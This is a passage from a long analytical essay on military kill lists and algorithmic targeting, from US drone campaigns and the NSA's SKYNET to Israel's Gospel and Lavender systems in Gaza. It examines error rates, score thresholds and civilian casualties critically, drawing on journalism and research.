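In McNeal's account, an analyst begins by assessing the person's place in the group. For a bomb maker, this means estimating how much his death would disrupt attacks, how many other bomb makers the group has, how long it would take to train another, and what the remaining members could still do. Killing one of ten equally skilled bomb makers may cause little immediate disruption, but the group could take months to replace him. The method can therefore justify killing a junior person with a rare skill. McNeal acknowledged that almost everyone in a group may eventually appear to contribute something.

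Network analysis further widened the pool of potential targets. McNeal's *Kill-Lists and Network Analysis*, published in Lawfare, quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said in 2009 that making a safe haven feel less safe led al-Qaeda's members to doubt their allies and plans. On this reasoning, killing someone the group can replace at once may still be useful because it frightens the other members.

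Officials from several agencies then vet the analyst's folder. They consider the suspect's identity, the risk to civilians, the intelligence they would lose by killing him, and whether his death might help the enemy recruit. At validation they ask whether killing him would be lawful and would advance national policy. Senior officials then see a one-page summary, called a baseball card, and vote to agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* adds that a vote need not be unanimous, and that dissent signals to the president or another approving official that the risk is greater.

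Officials therefore did consider strategy, but for one target at a time. An official could reasonably conclude that killing each of 20 bomb makers would help, without considering whether killing bomb makers for ten years would end the war. The pace of the meetings also discouraged argument. According to a book by the journalist Daniel Klaidman, quoted in Gregory's *Death sentences*, as many as 75 officials joined one type of video conference on targets. The conference's "machinelike pace" made Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, feel more like an observer than a participant.

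McNeal thought that having many reviewers made mistakes more likely to be noticed, but also let each reviewer say he had relied on the others. In Lawfare's *The Politics of Accountability for Targeted Killings*, he explained why politicians seldom pressed for stricter lists. A member of Congress gains little by defending a suspect's rights, but could lose an election if forces spare the suspect and he then carries out an attack. Officials who remove names probably face a similar risk, and people wrongly listed in places such as Kunar cannot vote against them.

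McNeal's figures on civilian harm are more favourable to the military. *Kill-Lists and Accountability*, an earlier version of the study, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of planned operations that followed the full procedure harmed civilians. Of those that did, 70 per cent involved a failure to identify the target, 22 per cent a weapon malfunction, and 8 per cent a deliberate decision to accept the harm. These figures come from the military's own records. If officers wrongly recorded dead civilians as enemies, the true rate was higher, and mistaken identity may have caused an even larger share of the cases.

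### The disposition matrix

By 2010 the National Security Council, the CIA and JSOC each had its own list. That year the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, began to combine them in a database called the disposition matrix. Whitlock, Miller and colleagues (2012) reported in the Washington Post that the matrix held suspects' biographies, locations and associates, and a plan for each place a suspect might appear. If a suspect travelled to Saudi Arabia, for example, the Saudis would arrest him. If he went to sea, the navy would capture him, and if he was in Yemen, American forces might kill him.

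Analysts from several agencies reviewed the names every three months and seldom objected. A panel under John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, then considered them, and only the White House could approve additions to the kill lists. Officials expected to keep adding names for years and broadly agreed that the operations would last at least another decade. One former official who had overseen the lists said he did not know when they would stop being useful.

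The standard for a target had fallen, as it had in earlier wars. Another former official admitted that the current "Number 4" was probably not as good as the Number 4 of seven years before, though he might still be dangerous. Pakistan's army chief asked the Americans how, after hundreds of drone strikes, they could still be working through a "top 20" list. He was asking for a strategic review, but according to Whitlock and colleagues, attempts within the administration to debate how long to use the lists failed.

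The philosopher of technology Jutta Weber thinks the databases themselves encourage the lists to grow. In *Keep Adding* and the conference paper *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, both from 2016, she argued that data mining is a search for correlations with no natural end. Older databases required designers to decide in advance what kinds of facts to store, while newer ones accept almost anything. Each new person, phone or journey can be compared with everything already there. A list of 744 people contains 276,396 possible pairs, and one more name adds another 744. Analysts can keep finding connections without knowing why two people are connected. *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence* later extended Weber's argument to Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza.

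Weber explains why software makes it easy to add suspects, but she did not measure how many entries the matrix gained or lost. Officials disagreed about whether the matrix was in use, and some said it was too cumbersome. In *Kill Lists, the Disposition Matrix, and the Permanent War* (2012), the law professor Robert Chesney questioned whether the matrix was significant, but he welcomed a tool that let agencies see the same options.

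Some lists also shrank. The number of al-Qaeda targets in Pakistan fell from as many as two dozen to fewer than ten by late 2012, although the CIA then aimed many of its strikes at the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group. In Yemen, however, the list stayed at 10 to 15 people despite 36 air strikes in 2012. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 128 American drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010 and three in 2016. Political leaders could therefore wind down such a campaign, even if the officials who ran it saw no end to it.

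### Strikes on people without names

A strike on a named person is called a "personality strike". *Predator Empire* (Shaw, 2013) recounts that from 2008 the CIA also carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan, in which it could attack people without knowing who they were if their behaviour fitted a suspicious pattern. *Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) described this as a move from named individuals to "patterns of life".

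The case for signature strikes is easy to see when several men are loading explosives into a truck, since waiting to learn their names could let them kill people. Other patterns are much more ambiguous. From the air, a tribal council may look much like a meeting of militants. On 17 March 2011, missiles killed about 40 people at Datta Khel in Pakistan, where elders had gathered to settle a dispute over a mine. Four Taliban members were present, but the local military commander had known of the meeting for ten days.

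The method of counting the dead made such errors harder to detect. Officials quoted by the New York Times in 2012 said the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. In 2016 the administration estimated that strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians since 2009. Independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801, according to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*.

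### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare targets

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, a program in which the National Security Agency (NSA) used phone records from Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers. SKYNET was an early attempt to score people by algorithm. It used their journeys, changes of handset, how often they switched off their phones and similar behaviour to score how closely they resembled known couriers, and produced a list of suspects for analysts to examine.

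Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and regularly met militants for work, so his travel resembled a courier's. The software had detected a real pattern in his movements, but phone records could not show the reason for it.

Even an accurate program will flag many innocent people if the people it seeks are rare. Let *N* be the population, *T* the number of real targets, *f* the share of innocent people whom the program wrongly flags and *s* the share of real targets it finds. The number wrongly flagged is *f* × (*N* − *T*), the number correctly flagged is *s* × *T*, and the chance that a flagged person is a real target is:

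*sT* / (*sT* + *f*(*N* − *T*))

At its best reported setting, SKYNET wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent of people, or 8 in every 100,000, and missed half of the known couriers. (E-International Relations omits the "per cent", which makes the stated error rate a hundred times larger.) Pakistan had about 190 million people. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many couriers there were, so the results below use three assumed totals.

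| Assumed number of real couriers | Couriers found | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 15,200 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,200 | 3 per cent |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,200 | 25 per cent |

Among the 55 million phone users mentioned in the slides, the program would wrongly flag about 4,400 people. If 1,000 of the users were couriers, about one in ten of the people flagged would be a courier. The actual error rate may also have been higher than it appears from the slides. According to Ars Technica, the NSA had only seven known couriers on which to train and test the program. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified in war crimes trials, warned that testing a program on the same profiles used to train it gives far too favourable a result.

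A second check can greatly improve the odds if it uses different evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 couriers among 190 million people, and analysts investigate everyone flagged by the first check. If they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and kept 90 per cent of the couriers flagged, about 450 couriers and 152 innocent people would remain, so three in four would be couriers.

The slides do not show that anyone used a SKYNET score to authorise a strike, or that the NSA put 15,000 people on a kill list. Analysts may have used the scores only to decide whom to investigate, for which a low success rate can be acceptable. Hayden did say in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata, meaning records of communications rather than their content, but his remark does not establish that SKYNET contributed to any strikes.

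### What Operation Haymaker achieved

Operation Haymaker was an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. Leaked slides record its results for 2012 and early 2013. They use "jackpot" for a person whom the mission set out to get, and "enemy killed in action" for others killed. For five months in 2012, they allow a direct comparison of raids with air strikes:

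| | Raids | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People captured | 61 | None listed |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Success rate on the slides | 48 per cent | 70 per cent |

The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so deaths of people other than the target do not affect it. Air strikes had a higher rate than raids, although almost nine in ten of the people they killed were not the intended targets. Some of these people may have been fighters, since commanders often travel with armed men. But The Intercept's source, who had worked on such missions, said that staff labelled dead men as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise. The raids left 61 people alive for questioning, which could reveal new suspects or show that soldiers had the wrong man.

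Over 14 months, air strikes killed 219 people and produced at least 35 "jackpots", the military's term for hitting an intended target. The military rated the loss of important al-Qaeda members in the region as "marginal" and noted that air strikes had killed one al-Qaeda target a year, whom the group could easily replace. It expected the effect on local supporters to be temporary without a long-term campaign. Commanders could take this assessment as a reason to stop or to carry on for longer, and the slides do not record what they decided.

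Night raids across the country killed fewer people per operation. Another slide covers Task Force 3-10, the special operations force for all of Afghanistan, from September 2011 to September 2012. The task force carried out more than 1,800 night operations and recorded killing or capturing 1,239 targets and 709 of their associates. Its troops reported firing shots in fewer than 9 per cent of missions. They also reported harming civilians in 14 incidents, a figure the source thought was much too low.

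Villagers could resent the raids even when few people were killed. The Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office, an Afghan research group, reported in 2011 that raids had increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. Their interviews suggested that troops had become more careful, but that raids on homes and mass detentions still turned people against the foreign forces. The interviews explain this anger well but cannot show how many people joined the insurgency because of it. A secret CIA study in 2009 gave a simpler reason for the limited results, judging that the Taliban was highly able to replace leaders it lost.

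### Did raids break al-Qaeda in Iraq?

Iraq offers the strongest case for the raid cycle. JSOC killed or captured many members of al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2006 to 2008, and violence fell sharply from the second half of 2007. Raids made it dangerous for the group's leaders to meet or use phones. In June 2010 General Ray Odierno, the American commander, said his forces had removed 34 of its top 42 leaders in about three months.

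But the raids had reached 300 a month by August 2006, well before the violence declined. An air strike had killed the group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, that June. Weekly attacks on the coalition rose from 950 just before his death to 1,400 three months later, according to Brookings' *Why Killing Enemy Leaders Rarely Works*. His death did not prevent the increase, though it may not have caused it, since Iraq was already sliding into civil war.

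Other changes came closer in time to the decline in violence. Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans turned against al-Qaeda, and the United States sent about 30,000 more troops in 2007. The Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting that August, and killings and expulsions had already separated Sunni and Shia residents in much of Baghdad. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro (2012) compared records of attacks with interviews with 70 officers. They concluded that the tribal revolt and the extra troops had worked together, and that neither would have been enough alone. Raids probably helped, especially once local people began to identify insurgents, but they were not the only cause of the decline.

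A study made in Baghdad at the time was much more critical. Rex Rivolo, an analyst who worked for the American command, compared attacks before and after forces removed local insurgent leaders. Cockburn (2026), in *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy*, reports that attacks rose by an average of 40 per cent in the immediate neighbourhood. According to a 2015 book by Cockburn, Rivolo studied about 200 leaders killed or captured between June and October 2007. In the 30 days after a leader was removed, attacks rose by 40 per cent within 3 kilometres of the leader's base and by 20 per cent within 5 kilometres. New leaders took over quickly and were often younger and keener to prove themselves.

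Attacks rose more close to the leader's base, which supports Rivolo's explanation. However, American troops may have removed leaders during offensives that also exposed the troops to more attacks, and 30 days is too short to capture a slow decline. Attacks across Iraq were falling by the end of the period he studied. *Beheading the Hydra*, which uses data from 2004 to 2009, may help reconcile the findings. In its data, insurgent attacks rose as forces used more violence against insurgents, then fell when that violence reached higher levels. A small campaign might therefore provoke more attacks while a very intense one wears the enemy down, though heavy fighting also coincided with the other changes in Iraq.

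### The dispute over killing leaders

Academics disagree partly because they compare different things. Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a government killed or captured a leader of a terrorist group. In a 2009 article she reported that 53 per cent of groups that lost leaders had collapsed, compared with 70 per cent of groups that had not lost leaders. Old, large or religious groups were especially resilient. She later argued that groups survive when they have clear procedures for replacing leaders and support from the local population.

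Her comparison may be unfair to the policy, because governments hunt the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which are hard to destroy anyway. Patrick Johnston tried to remove this problem in *Does Decapitation Work* (2012) by comparing successes with failures among 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Luck often decides the outcome, so a government that just misses a leader is probably facing much the same kind of enemy as one that hits him. Johnston found that success raised the chance of defeating the insurgency by roughly 30 percentage points and made insurgent attacks more likely to fall. In Peru, the Shining Path guerrillas declined steeply after police captured their leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Still, governments that catch a leader may also have better intelligence and stronger forces, so luck may not be the only difference between the successes and the failures.

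Bryan Price (2012) studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and also found that groups were more likely to end if they lost their leaders. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect was half as large for groups about ten years old and might disappear after twenty. Al-Qaeda was founded in 1988 and the Taliban in 1994, so by 2010 Price's results gave little reason to expect either to collapse after losing a leader.

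Strikes can also harm a group that survives them. After drone strikes killed several senior members of Islamic State in the spring of 2016, the group hunted for spies in its ranks and executed at least 43 people in three months, according to ICCT's *The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?*. Hayden had hoped for this kind of fear. But Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which lost 34 of its top 42 leaders in 2010, and it had captured Mosul four years later.

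Jordan, Johnston and Price mostly studied the loss of top leaders. Most of the people on the Afghan list in Kunar were in the third rank of importance, and the Haymaker slides come closer to showing what hunting them achieved. Even if Johnston is right about leaders like Guzmán, his findings do not show that killing or capturing hundreds of local commanders would defeat the Taliban, which returned to power in Kabul in August 2021.

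## Israel's target banks, from the 2006 Lebanon war to Gaza

Israel has fought the same armed groups repeatedly in Lebanon and the Gaza Strip, whereas American forces hunted insurgents across several countries and had to find most of them from scratch. Israeli intelligence officers therefore prepare for the next conflict by filling a target bank, a list of targets that aircraft can attack at short notice.

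In 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, for 34 days. As the war dragged on, Israeli generals complained that "the bank has run out of targets", according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (2026). The military treated this as a shortage rather than as a sign that bombing had achieved all it could, and found ways to produce more targets.

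### How Israel filled the bank

The methods came from the air force. Soviet-made air defences had inflicted heavy losses on Israeli aircraft in the 1973 Yom Kippur war, so the air force began to systematically collect and combine data on enemy missile sites. This contributed to a decisive victory over Syria in 1982. Amos Yadlin, who commanded military intelligence during the 2006 war, extended the methods to every kind of target.

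An air defence system has a limited number of launchers and radars, so analysts can tell when they have listed nearly all of them. A search for everything connected with Hamas has no obvious end, because the Palestinian movement, which took control of Gaza in 2007, ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing, and its members lived in ordinary homes.

Eventually the chief of staff had a bound book of Hamas targets and could choose one within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza. Preparing targets in quiet periods gives analysts and lawyers time to check them properly. The book was less useful for deciding whether another strike would stop the rockets.

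In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, in which hundreds of officers and soldiers used AI to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, quotes his remarks.

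Taken literally, Kochavi's figures mean a 730-fold increase. But Israel struck about 1,500 targets in Gaza in eight days in 2012, which at 50 a year would have used up 30 years of work. His lower figure probably described quiet years or one kind of target. The numbers of targets struck, which +972 Magazine compiled from several sources, give a better idea of the change:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
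|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could now create targets faster than it attacked them. By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

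One member of the new division said its staff worked through a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Officials in the Phoenix Program had worked under similar pressure, but they had no software that could produce targets fast enough to meet the quota.

### What the Gospel recommends

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. The military has not published its design. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for its investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which described the Gospel as one of several systems that automatically compare phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals.

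In one common method, software looked for phones that were close to their owners' home addresses. It flagged these phones and recorded their calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to judge whether they had found a wanted man. If they had, officers estimated the danger to civilians and planned a strike.

The Israeli military said that the Gospel improved its intelligence and allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it, and that the emphasis was on quantity. Most senior Hamas officials went into tunnels when a war began, so the system was especially useful for finding the homes of junior members. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so adding these homes could greatly enlarge the target bank.

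In the first five days of the 2023 war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed were "power targets", a class that included tower blocks, universities, banks and government offices. Israel had struck nine such targets in 2021. Three officers with experience of these strikes said that the destruction was meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, much as Lord Cherwell had expected homeless Germans to turn against the war. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official said that analysts could easily meet that condition because almost every building in Gaza had some connection with Hamas.

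Another security source, who had followed Hamas during the 2021 war, thought the loss of the towers did not influence its leaders. His judgement alone is not conclusive, but two years later the army bombed almost 150 times as many power targets, and no published assessment explains why it expected a better result.

### How Lavender scored people

Lavender identifies people as potential targets. Most of the public evidence on how officers used it comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. He did not name them, and nobody outside the military can compare their accounts with its records.

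According to these officers, programmers gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which characteristics these members shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples of signs that such a system might use, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, civilians also flee their homes and lose or share their phones, so these signs become less informative when the army most wants to use them.

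The choice of training examples also affected the scores. One officer who had worked with the data team said the team trained Lavender partly on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and on civil defence workers. Software trained on civil defence workers will tend to give other civil defence workers high scores.

About two weeks into the war, analysts checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were connected with Hamas. Commanders then allowed officers to use its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to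 his wife, but not that he had given it to a brother or son. B. said phones passed between men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

Other software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Several times it accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. The army usually attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down a whole house.

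If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true number could be quite different, since a sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points. The analysts also had to judge each case from the army's own intelligence, so an outdated record could lead them to confirm a wrong identification. Being "connected with Hamas" is also a looser test than belonging to its military wing.

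With the 20-second checks, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With hour-long checks, 100 officers working ten hours a day would need 37 days. Hundreds of officers were searching for targets, so the army could have examined the list more carefully, but not while bombing at the pace of the first weeks.

### What a lower threshold does to the list

In several officers' accounts, the pace of the bombing determined the length of the target list. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that his superiors constantly pressed for more targets. Another officer once added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Five officers told Kingsley that the army had encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day.

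A lower threshold also changes who is on the list. Suppose that software scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are fighters. Fighters tend to get higher scores but, like the couriers SKYNET looked for, they are rare, so civilians soon outnumber them as the threshold falls:

| Lowest score accepted | People on the list | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 per cent |
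| 80 | 25,000 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 28 per cent |
| 70 | 50,000 | 24,000 | 26,000 | 52 per cent |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the number of fighters on the list and multiplies the number of civilians by seven. Civilians make up 40 per cent of the 15,000 people added at this step and 76 per cent of the 25,000 added at the next, so the average error rate for the whole list understates the rate among new entries. If analysts had tested the software only at a threshold of 90, they would still quote an error rate of 10 per cent after the threshold was lowered.

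Changing the definition of a fighter can conceal the decline. Suppose 4,000 of the 7,000 civilians on the middle list are police officers and civil defence workers. If the army counts them as Hamas operatives, the recorded error rate falls from 28 per cent to 12 per cent, although the list contains the same people. B. said that the army sometimes defined operatives more broadly, and that Lavender then flagged police and civil defence staff who posed little danger to soldiers.

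The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has published Lavender's actual scores. But the same thing will happen with any scoring system whose high scores are more reliable than its low ones. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), an analysis from a British defence institute, warned that a low threshold could make a bombing campaign effectively indiscriminate. Weber added that officials might choose a low threshold anyway because they fear missing a suspect.

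### The military's account of Lavender

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. Its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman also defended the software as a tool for collecting and analysing information.

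On this account, Lavender is at most a decision-support system. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) pointed out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The disagreement is mainly about what people did with the results.

A 2023 lecture makes part of the military's denial hard to accept. The head of Unit 8200's data science centre, who appeared as "Colonel Yoav", described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit set the threshold and that people made the final decisions. Ranking people this way is a form of prediction, whatever the military calls the database. But he did not name Lavender, so he may have been describing another system.

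Kingsley's interviews support parts of both accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases that held suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's description. Some officers said they confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him discuss his role in the military wing. Three officers said that in other units, his presence in Lavender was enough. The military said that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both sides could be right if the military had a rule against this and some units ignored it.

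The officers Abraham interviewed also disagreed about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and that the lists reached their full length later. If the first officer was right, Lavender's lists may have played a smaller part than the others suggest. The limit of 20 permitted civilian deaths is better supported, because Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed military orders and confirmed the limit with officers who knew the orders.

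### Families in buildings that Hamas had left

Some of the errors in Gaza had little to do with AI. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians, he and his colleagues would check their records and often find that Hamas had moved out of the building and families had moved in. The military revalidated its targets periodically, but not often enough.

Keeping a target bank up to date takes more work as the bank grows. If 2 per cent of the buildings in a bank change use each month and nobody checks them, about 22 per cent of the entries will be out of date after a year. If each check takes an hour, checking every entry once a month would take 1,000 hours a month for a bank of 1,000 targets and 10,000 hours for a bank of 10,000. Updating old records competed with producing new targets, as it had before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

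War makes records go out of date much faster. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, according to the United Nations. Six officers told Kingsley that databases such as Lavender sometimes contained old information. Eight said that hours often passed between the last check on civilians and the strike. In one case that November, officers located a money changer for Islamic Jihad seven hours before aircraft attacked. The money changer had already left, and the strike killed two women.

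The army's method of counting civilians had a similar weakness. Officers divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many people remained in each. They usually assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) adds some independent evidence for such a system. In May 2024 its researchers found data on the military's evacuation website that appeared to come from tools for tracking people's movements and projecting civilian harm.

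A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how badly the method could fail. The military was aiming at a tunnel and hit the Malaka family's house, where 16 people had lived before the war. If 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have estimated that about three people were in the house. Two brothers who survived said that 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 of them died. The phone network had failed several hours earlier, so even tracing the residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

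Officers had little chance of finding out how often this happened. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether it had killed the intended person and how many civilians had died. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that the army dropped this battle damage assessment for strikes on junior militants to save time. They usually learned only that the building had collapsed. RUSI noted that without such feedback, a model cannot improve and may get worse.

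### The orders of October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, while fighting continued inside Israel, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to attack Hamas fighters of any rank and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians. They could sometimes risk harming five, and rarely ten or more.

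A senior officer told Kingsley that commanders believed Israel's existence was in danger and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. This explains why they wanted to act quickly better than it explains why they needed to bomb low-ranking men at home with their families. On 8 October another order allowed strikes to endanger a total of 500 civilians a day. Officials described this as a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said officers might read it as a quota. The army removed the limit two days later.

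Two attacks on the same man show the effect of the new rules. In 2014 Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, after telephoning two neighbours and dropping a small warning projectile on the roof. Nobody died, and al-Najjar escaped. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Israel knew whom it was attacking both times, so the main difference was what commanders allowed.

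The order of 7 October came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and it helps to explain why the army wanted them. B. said that before the war, Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so officers did not know who they were. The air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days, according to 11 of Kingsley's sources. Commanders had authorised killing tens of thousands of men whom their analysts could not yet name, and software was the quickest way to produce the names.

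Later changes in the rules affected the bombing even though the army still had the software. B. recalled that when commanders briefly lowered the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, his unit found it very hard to attack, because families were usually at home. On 5 November the leadership required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in most strikes on low-ranking militants. Israel used nearly 15,000 bombs and other munitions a month in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. Shortages of ammunition, American pressure and the destruction of most homes also contributed to the fall.

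Israel was also killing militants in their homes before it had Lavender. After the 2014 war, the Associated Press found that about 89 per cent of the people killed in air strikes on family homes were unarmed residents. The software allowed such strikes on a much larger scale. RUSI concluded that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it, and blamed people's choices for this. An Israeli source told The Economist that AI helps a careful officer avoid harming civilians, but will also help an officer who only wants more targets.

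The 2014 Gaza war killed about 2,250 Palestinians, or about 0.4 for each target struck. By 11 November 2023 the new war had killed 11,078, or about 0.7 per target. These ratios are rough, because they include fighters and people who died in ground combat. The Economist reported that modern Israeli and American systems are far better than their predecessors at limiting civilian deaths per strike. That may be true when commanders want to use them that way, but in Gaza any accuracy the software added was not enough to offset the looser rules.

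The decision to bomb so many homes therefore came mostly from command policy, though software did much to help the army carry it out for so long. In 2006, 2014 and 2021, running out of targets had limited what the air force could usefully bomb. This limit was accidental and a poor substitute for strategic review, but Lavender and the Gospel removed it. One officer told Abraham that if commanders called off a strike, his team moved on to the next name, because another 36,000 were waiting.

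### How many of the dead were fighters

In November 2023 the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Officials in Gaza then counted 14,800 dead, so militants made up between 7 and 20 per cent of the total.

*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, reported the contents of a classified Israeli database as of May 2025. Military intelligence listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It was certain that 7,330 of them were dead and thought that another 1,570 probably were. These 8,900, most of them junior, made up about 17 per cent of the more than 53,000 people reported killed by then. The investigation based its estimate of civilian deaths on the remaining 83 per cent.

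+972 Magazine's headline called this figure a minimum, while Arab News' headline, *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025), presented it as a maximum. The figure could be too high or too low. Israel may have killed fighters it never identified, which would lower the civilian share. The official death toll leaves out many bodies under the rubble, and some people on the army's list may not have been fighters, which would raise it. If Israel had killed 15,000 fighters, civilians would still make up about 72 per cent of the dead.

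Israeli officials publicly claimed that far more militants had been killed than the database recorded. A retired Israeli general quoted by Arab News said the announced numbers had "absolutely no connection" with what was happening. The discrepancy resembles the one in American claims about trucks in Laos, except that here the lower figure was in the military's own records.

### Whether the bombing defeated Hamas

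Israel's declared aim was to destroy Hamas. By the army's own count, 19 months of war, including one of the most intense bombing campaigns of the century, had killed only about 19 per cent of the militants on its list. That figure is an incomplete measure of the damage to Hamas, since Israel also wounded and captured fighters, destroyed weapons and killed senior commanders.

In early January 2025, AP's *New Israeli airstrikes in Gaza humanitarian zone and elsewhere* described Hamas as greatly weakened but able to regroup repeatedly in areas that Israeli troops had left. The bombing and ground war severely damaged the group, but it survived as an organisation that could negotiate, and it agreed to a ceasefire with Israel in October 2025, two years after the attack.

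B. thought that attacking Hamas had made Israelis safer in the short term but that grieving families would give Hamas many recruits over the next ten years. Studies of Vietnamese hamlets and Iraqi insurgents support this prediction only indirectly. Another officer Abraham interviewed, A., said that nobody around him had thought about what would happen in Gaza after the war. He worked in a targeting room, so he could not know everything that ministers discussed. But the officers who supplied the targets were working towards a daily number, and none described being asked how many more strikes it would take to destroy Hamas.

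## Project Maven and faster American targeting, 2017 to 2026

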